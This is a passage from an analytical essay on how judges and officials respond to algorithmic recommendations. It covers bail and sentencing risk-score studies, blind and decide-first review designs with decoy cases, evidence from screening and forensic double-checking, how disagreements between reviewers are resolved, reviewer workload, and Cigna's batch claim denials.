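Randomisation provides a way to compare the two groups anyway. Chance decided which cases got the printout, so the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond should be the same in both groups. Each of these people either gets a signature bond, where researchers can see the good behaviour, or gets cash bail unnecessarily. If the visible share is one point higher in one group, the share with unnecessary cash bail must be one point lower. In symbols,

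$$FP_1 - FP_0 = TN_0 - TN_1,$$

where $FP$ is the share of all cases with unnecessary cash bail, $TN$ is the share of people who got a signature bond and behaved well, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the printout. Nobody can observe either $FP$, but the difference between them follows from numbers that are in the records.

In the group with the printout, 53.1% of people received a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 52.4% in the group without it, so unnecessary cash bail was about 0.7 points lower with the printout. The share who received a signature bond and did commit a new crime was also lower with the printout, at 21.3% compared with 22.4%. Together, these differences amount to 1.7 points fewer mistakes, which could easily be chance. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in mistakes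 for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. The raw counts have a margin of error of about seven points either way, so they rule out a large effect but not a benefit or harm of a few points.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the county had followed the algorithm automatically. The algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. They could calculate only a range for the algorithm's mistakes, because it would have released some people on whom the judge imposed cash bail, but the range was narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would have imposed more unnecessary bail. Llama 3, an older language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts about each person.

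Whether the judge or the algorithm did better overall depends on how bad an unnecessary cash bail is compared with a missed court date or a violent crime. For missed court dates, the judge's decisions were clearly better if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed date. For violent crimes, they were better even if an unnecessary cash bail is only about a third as bad as a violent crime. The algorithm was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried.

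These were interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report, which found that the printout influenced decisions more clearly. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout and 58% without it. But the printout did not change the rate of missed court dates or new crimes, the number of days people spent in jail, or the measures of racial fairness.

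Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons why the crime rate didn't change. The scores didn't separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and bail itself seems to have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not with cash bail. If so, even perfect use of a perfect score could hardly have reduced crime, so the unchanged crime rate doesn't show whether the commissioners used the advice well.

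### Sentencing in Virginia

In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing that was meant to keep low-risk people out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges responded to it but also systematically departed from its recommendations. The study detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. An earlier version of the paper found that people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores shorter ones, but that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

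Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice. Such departures aren't necessarily mistakes. For example, youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more often, but a judge at sentencing may also consider a young offender less to blame.

The departures also led to longer sentences for black defendants, which is harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider this a possible sign of bias against people from another group. If judges follow recommendations of leniency more readily for white defendants, that is selective adherence. The records can't prove it, because judges may have reacted to facts that the researchers couldn't see. Still, a court that relies on human overrides as a safeguard should check who benefits from them.

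Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations to avoid prison. In the simulation, fewer people went to prison, sentences were shorter, and reoffending rose slightly. They assumed that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges imprisoned some of them because of warning signs that the score didn't include, the true increase in reoffending would be larger.

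### Which overrides help

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

To find out whether the overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues had to separate judges' skill from their leniency, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more missed court dates and new arrests. So they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how often the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been rearrested.

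Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so the researchers couldn't observe how they would have behaved if released. To estimate this, the researchers relied on the court assigning judges almost at random. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, and their cases show how such defendants behave. The researchers extrapolated from these cases to estimate what would happen if a judge released all of them. The result depends heavily on this estimate. If the researchers had assumed only that the unobserved outcomes might be all good or all bad, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

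With this method, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little, and too little to pretrial officers' warnings, such as a warning that the defendant might harm a victim or witness. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.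 In the model from the first section, the better judges used the unrecorded facts $U$ well, while the weaker ones added noise $\varepsilon$.

These judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to discover evidence like the employer's letter in the housing claim. The law also allowed them to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new crimes, which makes the study a fair test of prediction but not of legal judgment in general. An official who decides whether a redundancy payment counts as income is interpreting a rule, and might do much better than these judges.

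The results differ from those from Dane County, where the algorithm alone did worse than the judge, but the two studies tested different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations as issued, including the county's choice of threshold, whereas Angelova and colleagues adjusted the threshold to match each judge. An algorithm can rank people well and still recommend bail too often. Tools also vary in quality. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) in which a machine-learning model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%, compared with the judges' actual decisions.

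### Do judges rely on scores too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence from these studies "does not suggest over-reliance". They think the frequent overrides, the small effects on outcomes and the fading influence in Virginia should calm fears of automation bias in courts.

Judges don't simply approve whatever the algorithm recommends, but a judge who often overrides it can still follow it in the wrong cases. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges overrode more than half of all recommendations to detain. Even so, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain. People just above and below that score are very similar, so most of the fall is probably due to the score and recommendation that the judge saw.

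*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a Kentucky study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi don't cite, found a larger effect. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Kentucky's judges already had risk scores when the state added explicit recommendations, so the effect of the recommendation could be studied separately from that of the prediction, as the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* explains. Albright argues that judges face less blame for mistakes when they have a recommendation to follow. If a released person commits a crime, the judge can point out that the system recommended release.

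This is better evidence for the role of blame than the Greek teachers' answers about responsibility, because the judges' actual decisions changed. It should also worry anyone designing a review of refusals, because confirming a refusal is then the safer choice for the reviewer. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* builds a mathematical model on the same idea, in which a judge treats the recommendation as a default and is reluctant to depart from it.

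PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing for a man who had missed a court date and had three pending cases, one over a fight with his fiancée. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail and the defence for a signature bond. The commissioner called it a close call and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". Following it may well have been sensible, since advice is most useful when the other evidence is balanced. But if the advice is wrong in such a case, nothing else will correct it.

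Some older research found larger effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 analysis by Viljoen and colleagues that combined 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with risk assessment. That would reduce an incarceration rate of 40% to about 30%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and courts often introduce risk scores along with other reforms.

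Nearly all of this evidence is American. Judges in the Pakistani trial of JudgeGPT received no recommendations. Judges might follow a risk score more closely in countries where they have less discretion or where a superior checks their work. They might ignore risk scores if they see them as a threat to their independence.

Risk scores may also be a poor guide to how judges will respond to language models, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review does not cover document generation. The PSA reduces a few facts to a number without giving the judge an argument for accepting it. In Dane County it also predicted poorly. A judge who disregards a weak score might still accept a well-argued draft ruling. Judges in Virginia used their scores less over time, but their tool was not improving each year as language models are.

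### What weak influence means for blind review

Hiding the algorithm's answer may be worthwhile even if judges often ignore algorithms, because a modest influence can matter a lot when a human reviews only adverse outcomes. When the Dane County algorithm recommended cash bail, seeing the recommendation reduced the judge's override rate from 57% to 48%, a fall of about 15%. Suppose that seeing the program's refusals reduced the housing official's grants by the same proportion, whether or not the refusals were right.

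| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official does not see the refusals | 105 | 960 | 1,065 |
| Official sees the refusals | 194 | 906 | 1,100 |

The total barely changes, but the number of wrongful refusals nearly doubles.

Some reviewers reject good advice, which is a different problem that blind review doesn't solve. Suppose the official is like the weaker judges in Angelova and colleagues' study and grants a fifth of the refused claims more or less at random. She corrects 140 wrongful refusals but makes 480 wrongful grants, so there are 1,640 errors in total, compared with 1,300 if nobody reviewed the refusals. Hiding the program's answer wouldn't help her, because her mistakes come from how she reads the file.

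A city therefore needs to know how well its reviewers decide on their own before it hides the algorithm's answer from them. Choosing only the best reviewers is difficult. Judges in Angelova and colleagues' study handled about 600 cases each on average, and the researchers could estimate what share beat the algorithm but generally couldn't tell which ones did. Training may be more practical. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which facts outside the algorithm are relevant, such as whether a defendant can afford bail.

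Another option is to show the advice only where it is likely to help. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Dane County data to estimate the best rule of this kind for predicting new crimes. That rule would show the judge the recommendation only for people with fairly high scores on both scales and a flag for violence. Compared with never showing the recommendation, it would reduce the rate of mistakes by about one percentage point, so hiding the recommendation in every case would have made decisions only slightly less accurate.

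## Hiding the algorithm's answer from the reviewer

The official in the housing example saw none of the program's output. A case-handling system can reveal the program's answer in many places, so deleting the word "refused" from her screen is not enough to hide it.

### What to hide and what to leave

Hiding the algorithm's answer requires hiding both the result and the score, since anyone who knows the threshold can work out the result from the score. The program's explanation also reveals the result, because "income above the limit" only makes sense as an explanation for a refusal. A draft letter is worse, because it also gives the reviewer an argument she can adopt.

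Labels that reveal the algorithm's answer are easier to overlook. A reviewer can infer a refusal from a queue called "refusals", or from the due date if the city gives refusals a ten-day target and everything else a month.

The order of the file matters too. If the system places the March bank statement on top and highlights the deposit, the official starts with the evidence behind the program's decision. *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment with AI summaries of user reviews, found that the summaries changed people's opinions more when read before the reviews than after. The reviews had the same influence in either position. The experiment studied consumers, not housing officials, but a city that wants to include a machine-written summary should probably put it last. If every file follows the same order, such as the form, then the claimant's statement, then the documents by date, the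 order doesn't reveal what the program decided.

The claimant can also reveal the result to the official. If the city immediately tells him that the program has refused his claim, he may write in to protest, and the official will read his letter. The city still needs his explanation, so it could ask every claimant about unusual deposits before the program decides, then wait to send notice of the program's decision until the official has finished.

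Blind review should hide the program's conclusion from the official but keep the evidence, the claimant's arguments and the law. For other items in the file, the city can ask whether the same item would appear in the same form if the program had granted the claim. The bank statement passes this test, as does a total of the year's deposits if every file has one, but a flag reading "irregular income" fails. If the program searched tax records and found a second salary, the official needs to see the tax record itself, and the claimant needs a chance to respond to it.

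Forensic scientists have developed rules for this kind of sorting. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. An official investigation found that the error arose partly from circular reasoning, because examiners let the suspect's print influence what they saw in the print from the scene. *Biased and Biasing* describes the remedy, *linear sequential unmasking*, in which an examiner analyses the crime-scene evidence before seeing anything from the suspect. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains an expanded version, which orders all the relevant information so that experts begin with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A housing official following this method would read a claimant's bank statements before the notes of a colleague who had dealt with the claimant last year, and would see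 the program's answer last, if at all.

### What the queue gives away

A perfectly clean file is no use if the official knows that only refusals reach her. The city can add decoy cases, but it needs a lot of them. With $A$ adverse cases and a wanted adverse share $p$, the queue holds

$$\frac{A}{p}$$

files, and the decoys are whatever exceeds $A$. In the housing example, $A$ is 3,100.

| Share of refusals in the queue ($p$) | Decoy cases | Files to review |
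|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 3,100 |
| 75% | 1,033 | 4,133 |
| 50% | 3,100 | 6,200 |
| 31% | 6,900 | 10,000 |

The program refuses 31% of all claims, so the official learns nothing from receiving a file when refusals also make up 31% of the files she reviews ($p = 0.31$). But by then she is reviewing every claim, and the program saves no work. At 50% she still has a hint, since a file on her desk is more likely than the average claim to be a refusal. Each further reduction in the share of refusals also takes more decoys. The first 1,033 lower it by 25 percentage points, and the next 25 points take twice as many.

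Decoys also change the mix of cases the official sees. In a queue of refusals alone, 77% of the claimants deserve to lose, and an official who reads such files all day may start to expect claimants to deserve refusal. Adding 3,100 randomly chosen decoys lowers the figure to about 43%.

Fingerprint laboratories have the same difficulty. Their guidelines require a second examiner to verify every declared match, while checks on other conclusions are optional. A verifier who receives a file can therefore guess what the first examiner decided. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, point out that verification is blind only if the verifier receives a mix of conclusions.

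The decoys must also look like the other files. Randomly chosen grants will include many simple claims from people with one salary and no odd deposits, and an official may soon learn to recognise them. The city could instead choose grants close to the program's threshold. The Houston laboratory described in *Blind testing in firearms* slips made-up test cases into its examiners' ordinary work, and staff match the packaging, the way police submit evidence and the type of offence to those of real cases. A housing office has thousands of real grants, so it doesn't need to invent any. It should pay the claimants whose files serve as decoys straight away, so that the test doesn't delay their rent money, and hide the payment from the official.

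A consent scheme can supply decoys without extra work, because officials already have to decide the claims of people who declined the algorithm. In the mixed queue described earlier, only 32% of the files were refusals, nearly the same share as in the last row of the table. This works only while enough people choose to have a human decide.

Canada takes a simpler approach with visas, training officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. Officers still know the application wasn't automatically approved, and ignoring that is harder than not knowing it.

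### Blind second opinions in screening and forensic science

Breast cancer screening provides much more evidence than law does on hiding an earlier opinion from a reviewer. In England, two trained readers examine every woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. The software can hide the first reader's opinion from the second, showing only the word "Entered". Because the second reader sees every woman's images, receiving a case doesn't reveal what the first reader decided.

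*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blind and unblinded second readings for 1,119,191 women at 43 centres, all of which sent disagreements to arbitration. The first two rows below are estimates for women attending their first screening.

| | Second reader blind | Second reader not blind |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader recalls when the first did | 69.8% | 74.7% |
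| Second reader recalls when the first did not | 2.33% | 2.32% |
| Women recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| All women with a cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.86% |

Readers who could see a decision to recall followed it somewhat more often, but seeing a decision not to recall had no such effect. Blind reading was associated with fewer recalls and no fewer cancers found, so a larger share of the recalled women had cancer.

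The differences are modest, and blinding may not have caused all of them. First readers, who have no earlier opinion to follow, also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind (5.09% against 5.35%), possibly because centres that used blinding had more experienced staff. But blind reading was also associated with fewer recalls at the six centres that used both methods.

In forensic science the effect on agreement looks much larger. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, describe the only empirical study of verification in firearms work, which used real European cases. The odds that the second examiner disagreed with the first were five times higher when the second was blind. If unblinded examiners disagreed in 2% of cases, for example, blind ones would disagree in about 9%. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition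 decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

Scurich and Albright consider unblinded verification worse than ineffective because it makes one opinion look like two. In a 2023 proficiency test, an examiner wrongly matched two bullets, and the colleague who verified the result knew the examiner's answer and agreed without discussion. In a Rhode Island case, examiners matched cartridge cases that had visibly come from different guns. Scientific American reports that they focused on the few marks that lined up, and that unblinded verification compounded the mistake.

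Blind examiners disagreed more often in the European cases, but nobody knew the true answers, so they may have been catching mistakes or making new ones. OSAC's *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025), a statement of research needs from an American forensic standards body, says it is unclear whether blind verification of fingerprints is more accurate than open verification. It adds that blind verification is expensive and that no complete, well-designed study of the costs and benefits has appeared.

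The fingerprint experiment by Ulery and colleagues partly fills the gap, because the researchers knew which prints came from the same finger. They had 169 examiners compare about 100 pairs each. In 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, examiners declared only six false matches. No two examiners made the same one, so an independent second review would probably have caught all six. Missed matches were far more common, at 7.5%, and a second review would have caught most of them but not all. Blinding helps when one examiner makes a mistake but not when the evidence misleads nearly everyone, as it did on one pair with a badly distorted print, where 15 of 18 examiners wrongly ruled out a match.

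### Hiding only the source

A city could show the official the earlier result without telling her that it came from a machine. This is easy and needs no decoys, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved, because people also follow other people's results, as the screening readers and firearms examiners did. In the Greek marking experiment, teachers kept about half of a harsh error whether they thought it came from a colleague or an AI.

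It could even backfire, because an official who sees "earlier assessment: refused" may imagine that a senior colleague made the assessment. In the firearms study, examiners deferred more when the first examiner had a higher professional status than they did.

### The information that blinding discards

The main objection to blind review is that the program may be right more often than the official, in which case hiding its answer deprives the official of good evidence.

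The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows how much an expert could gain from seeing an algorithm's answer. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the 227 radiologists, using the judgments of five specialists as the standard. The best possible combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own reading would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists.

On average, the radiologists got none of this gain. Seeing the AI's prediction made their assessments more accurate when it put the probability of disease near zero, and less accurate when the prediction was uncertain. They gave the AI's evidence a weight of about 0.26 and their own a weight of about 0.88. Perfect reasoning would give each a weight of 1, after allowing for the overlap between them. The radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI.

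The August 2026 version of the paper therefore recommends giving cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help. If missing a disease costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case, but if it costs a great deal, radiologists should take part in about 51% of cases, mostly without AI help.

This supports combining an algorithmic first decision with a blind human one, but with a different routing rule. Agarwal and colleagues would mostly send human reviewers the cases in which the AI has low confidence, whereas the city sends them the refusals. If the city reviewed only low-confidence cases, an official might never have seen the man's housing claim, because the program could have classified his deposit as income with high confidence.

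The recommendation also depends on how people currently use predictions. If radiologists learned to combine their own judgment with the AI's predictions properly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI help. The paper also cautions that its finding may not carry over to generative AI. A language model that points to a clause in a tenancy agreement provides something different from a probability.

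### Deciding first and then looking

In decide-first review, the official records her own decision before she sees the program's answer. The aim is to keep her judgment independent while still giving her the information in that answer.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested this in two experiments on criminal cases. In the smaller one, Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants from witness statements. A fictitious AI rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, and in the last case its rating contradicted the witnesses. Half of the participants gave their own judgment and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating. The other half did these steps in the reverse order. The confirm-or-change screen imitated RisCanvi, a risk tool for prisoners in Catalonia, whose users reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

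When the AI was wrong, 66.2% of people who hadn't yet seen its rating judged the case correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. But most of this advantage disappeared once the first group saw the rating and could confirm or change their judgment. At that step, their success rate fell to 43.2%, compared with 34.2% for people who had seen the rating from the start, a difference small enough to be chance.

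Of the 74 participants who judged first, only ten ended up with the AI's wrong rating, while 32 sided with the witnesses and 32 chose "medium". A housing official has no medium option, but she can ask for another document and put the file aside, which leaves the claimant without his money, as a refusal would.

The larger experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave similar results. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who hadn't seen the AI's answer put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 among those who had. At the confirm-or-change step, only about 30% in each group got all three misleading cases right. Seeing correct advice early helped in the smaller experiment but made no clear difference in the larger one. The participants were lay people with nothing at stake, so the effects may differ in size among officials.

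Experts' estimates can shift a good deal too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, measured how far participants moved from their own independent estimate towards the AI's:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{own estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{own estimate}}.$$

On average, participants moved 51% of the way from their own answer to the AI's. At that rate, an official who set a monthly repayment at €300 and then saw the program's figure of €200 would end at €249. Participants moved further toward the AI's answer when they were short of time, as reviewers often are.

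In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants judged the manner of death in cases of a single gunshot wound. They changed conclusions based on the autopsy to fit the background information, regardless of which they saw first. This may not be a mistake, because the autopsy contributes relatively little in such cases. But it suggests that recording a first opinion doesn't commit people to it.

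However, some evidence supports showing reviewers the algorithm's answer after they have made their own decision. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen on pre-trial risk, in which people who predicted both before and after seeing the algorithm's answer were the most accurate group. They also cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on judging food, in which people who decided first did better when the AI's advice was wrong than people who saw the advice straight away. Deciding first is therefore probably better than seeing the answer at the start. Whether deciding first is also better than never seeing the answer depends on how the reviewer uses the answer.

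When an official reviews only claims that the program has refused, seeing its answer is likely to change her decisions in only one direction, from grant to refusal. The answer agrees with her if she would have refused the claim anyway, but gives her a reason to change her mind if she would have granted it.

If she can't tell which of her grants were mistaken, backing down raises total errors, just as following the program from the start did. If she could tell well enough to withdraw half of her mistaken grants but only a tenth of the correct ones, total errors would fall from 1,065 to about 945, but wrongful refusals would still rise from 105 to about 165.

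A better design would show the reviewer facts about the case after she decides, but keep the program's conclusion hidden. It could flag that she never opened the April statement, or that two documents give different household sizes, and she could check either point in a minute. The prompts would have to cover neglected evidence in the claimant's favour as readily as evidence against him, and appear on decoy cases too. This would keep much of the program's usefulness without making the reviewer guess how far to trust it.

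### When the reviewer and the algorithm disagree

If the queue contained only refusals, the official could disagree with the program only by granting a claim it had refused. The outcome would then be the same whether the city's rule was that the human prevails or that the favourable result prevails. Adding decoys makes the choice of rule matter, because an official will sometimes refuse a claim that the program granted.

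The table uses the queue of 6,200 files with 3,100 random decoys. Every reviewer wrongly decides 15% of claims, independently of the program and of other reviewers.

| Rule | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The favourable result prevails | 105 | 960 | 1,065 |
| The official prevails | 530 | 731 | 1,261 |
| A third reviewer decides all disagreements | 258 | 459 | 717 |
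| The program's grants stand, and a third reviewer decides the other disagreements | 194 | 654 | 848 |

Letting the official's decision override the program's in every file gives the worst total. She would refuse about 425 people whose claims the program had correctly granted, and who would have kept their benefit if the city hadn't picked them as decoys. The city should let the program's grants stand, or at least require another person to confirm any refusal.

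A third reviewer makes the total much smaller, since two of the three decision-makers have to be wrong for the outcome to be wrong. But this requires up to 1,609 more decisions, and it takes the benefit away from some deserving people whom the official believed. Contested files are also likely to be difficult, so a third reviewer would probably err in more than 15% of them. For housing benefit, where the claimant has the most to lose, the official's grant should probably stand. A third reviewer makes more sense in a dispute between two businesses, or in a bail case where a mistaken release could endanger someone.

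The effect of blinding also depends on the rule for resolving disagreements. A Dutch screening programme recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall. According to Cooper and colleagues, blinding the second reader there was associated with a rise in the share of cancers caught, from 75.5% to 83.1%, and in recalls, from 2.9% to 3.3%. In England, blinding was associated with fewer recalls. Blind readers disagree more often, and a disagreement led to a recall in the Dutch programme but to arbitration in the English one. A city that lets the favourable result prevail follows the Dutch rule, so it should expect blinding to produce more grants, both right and wrong. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports this trade-off in 99,013 Dutch screenings, where blind second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer.

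The third reviewer should be blind as well. If all disagreements go to her, the program refused 59% of the files she sees and granted the rest, so she can't infer much about its answer from receiving a file. If the program's grants stand, she sees only claims that the program refused and the official granted, so the city needs decoys again.

The city also should not settle disagreements by having the reviewers talk them over. Most of the English centres used group consensus, but according to Forensic Resources' summary of the firearms study, higher-status examiners have a large influence on how such discussions end. Agudo and colleagues would have an outside auditor or a committee decide. An agency that lacks the resources to do this for every dispute could be selective. SWGFAST's *Standard for the Application of Blind Verification of Friction Ridge Examinations* (2012), written for fingerprint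 laboratories, suggests blind verification where a conclusion rests on a single print, where the print comes from an incriminating place such as the trigger of a murder weapon, or where the verifier and the examiner differ greatly in experience. In a housing office, the equivalent might be a refusal that depends on one bank entry.

### Who writes the reasons

Whoever makes the final decision should write the reasons for it, based on the evidence. If the official confirms a refusal because the household is too small for the flat, the claimant should receive that explanation, even if the program refused because of the March deposit. The program's reason played no part in the official's decision, and sending both would leave the claimant unsure which to contest.

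Under decide-first review, the reviewer should write brief reasons before seeing the program's answer. If she then changes her mind, she should add which piece of evidence persuaded her, because a claimant cannot respond to "the program disagreed." A third reviewer should likewise write her own reasons without reading the official's, since those would reveal the earlier decision and, if persuasive, could sway her toward it.

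When the official refuses a decoy (a claim that the program granted) and the grant stands, the claimant should receive only the notice of the grant. The official's reasons for refusing should go to whoever checks the program for wrongful grants. In a lawsuit, though, a result that favours one party is a loss for the other, and the loser needs reasons. A judge would have to study the file and write them, so the court can't leave such a result entirely to the program.

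## Keeping the number of reviews within what reviewers can do

Blind review takes longer than signing off a program's answer, because the official has to read the whole file and reach her own decision. The decoy cases that keep her from guessing the program's answer add to the files she has to read. If the city doesn't employ enough officials, files will pile up or they will read them faster.

### How many officials the city needs

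Suppose a careful review takes 45 minutes and an official has 1,400 hours a year for cases, after leave, training and meetings. In the last column of the table, a fifth of that time is left free.

| Files to review | Hours a year | Officials, fully used | Officials, 80% used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,100 refusals | 2,325 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 3,100 refusals and 3,100 decoys | 4,650 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| The same, plus a third reviewer for 1,609 disagreements | 5,857 | 4.2 | 5.2 |

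Without the program, officials would decide all 10,000 claims, which would take 7,500 hours, or the full working time of 5.4 officials. Reviewing only the refusals saves more than two thirds of that work. With decoys the saving falls to 38%, and with a third reviewer for every disagreement it falls to 22%. A city that bought the program to save on salaries will be tempted to drop the decoys first.

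The spare time in the last column matters because claims don't arrive evenly. If reviews take an average time $S$ and new files arrive at a rate $\lambda$, the official's *utilisation*, the share of her time that the files take up, is $\rho = \lambda S$. Let $W$ be the average time from a file's arrival to its completion. On average there are $\lambda W$ files in the office, and each one ahead of a new file delays it by $S$. The new file then needs its own review, so

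$$W = S + \lambda W S, \quad\text{which gives}\quad W = \frac{S}{1-\rho}.$$

At 80% utilisation, a file spends 3.75 hours in the office, five times the review time. At 95% it spends 15 hours, or 20 times the review time, and at 99%, which takes only 4% more files than 95%, it spends 75 hours. These are hours of case work, and a working day has about six of them, so 75 hours is more than twelve working days.

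The formula assumes that one official reviews files in order of arrival, that files arrive at random, and that the workload stays steady long enough for delays to settle around an average. It also assumes that review times vary a great deal, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly 45 minutes, a file at 95% utilisation would spend about 10.5 times the review time in the office instead of 20. Having two officials share one queue would reduce delays by a similar amount. Bursts of claims, for example after a factory closes, make delays longer.

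These delays are still only days. Waits of many months usually mean that more work arrives than the office can do. The formula then no longer applies, and the queue keeps growing. If the city gave one official all 3,100 refusals, she would fall behind by about 1,230 files a year, and a claimant whose file arrived at the end of the first year would wait roughly eight months.

The least realistic assumption is that the official works at the same pace however many files are waiting. She will probably speed up if a thousand claimants are in the queue and a manager is asking about it.

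### What a heavy workload does to judgment

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 papers on automation bias and named workload and time pressure among the conditions that affect it. The legal article *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* quotes their conclusion that the bias is "fairly robust" across fields and points out that until recently none of the evidence came from public administration. Much of it came from aviation and healthcare.

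Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) report in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that people monitor an automated system less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also conclude that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, so a training course is unlikely to make up for a shortage of staff.

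Checking less is also linked to mistakes in medicine. In an experiment on electronic prescribing, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people checked prescriptions less when software was helping them, and that those who checked less made more errors when the software was wrong. But another prescribing experiment, with 120 participants, found that neither interruptions nor more complex tasks changed how often people followed wrong advice. Evidence on experience is also mixed. According to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for healthcare staff, confidence in one's own decisions reduces reliance on technology, while familiarity with the technology can make people doubt their instincts.

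Blind review should remove much of this effect, because an official who can't see the program's answer can't defer to it. But she may still skip the employer's letter if forty files are waiting.

She may also miss mistakes because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, the searchers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% of the images did, they missed 30%. Mistakes are not rare in the housing example, where 23% of the refusals are wrong. But if a better program wrongly refused only 2% of deserving claimants, about 5.5% of its refusals would be wrong, and the official might find a smaller share of those mistakes. Finding a tool in an image is a different task from noticing that a deposit was a redundancy payment, so we don't know how large the effect would be in a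 benefits office. Decoys should help, since most of them deserve a grant.

The best-known study of tired judges is also the most disputed. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of each session to almost zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) replied that the order of cases wasn't random, because prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last. Glöckner (2016) added that favourable rulings took longer. If judges avoid starting long cases just before a break, the share of favourable rulings will fall even if the judges become no harsher. Glöckner's simulations suggested that this could explain a good part of the drop.

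So the study is weak evidence that hunger or fatigue changes verdicts. It does show how easily an effect of case order can be mistaken for a change in judgment. A housing office could avoid this mistake by giving officials their files in random order, then checking whether similar claims fare worse at four in the afternoon than at ten in the morning.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it for medical reasons. In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records showing how Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, handled these reviews. Cigna's PXDX system compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses that the company considered acceptable for it. Where they didn't match, a doctor signed the denial. Former employees said that the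 doctors signed in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one told the reporters, adding that 50 denials took ten seconds.

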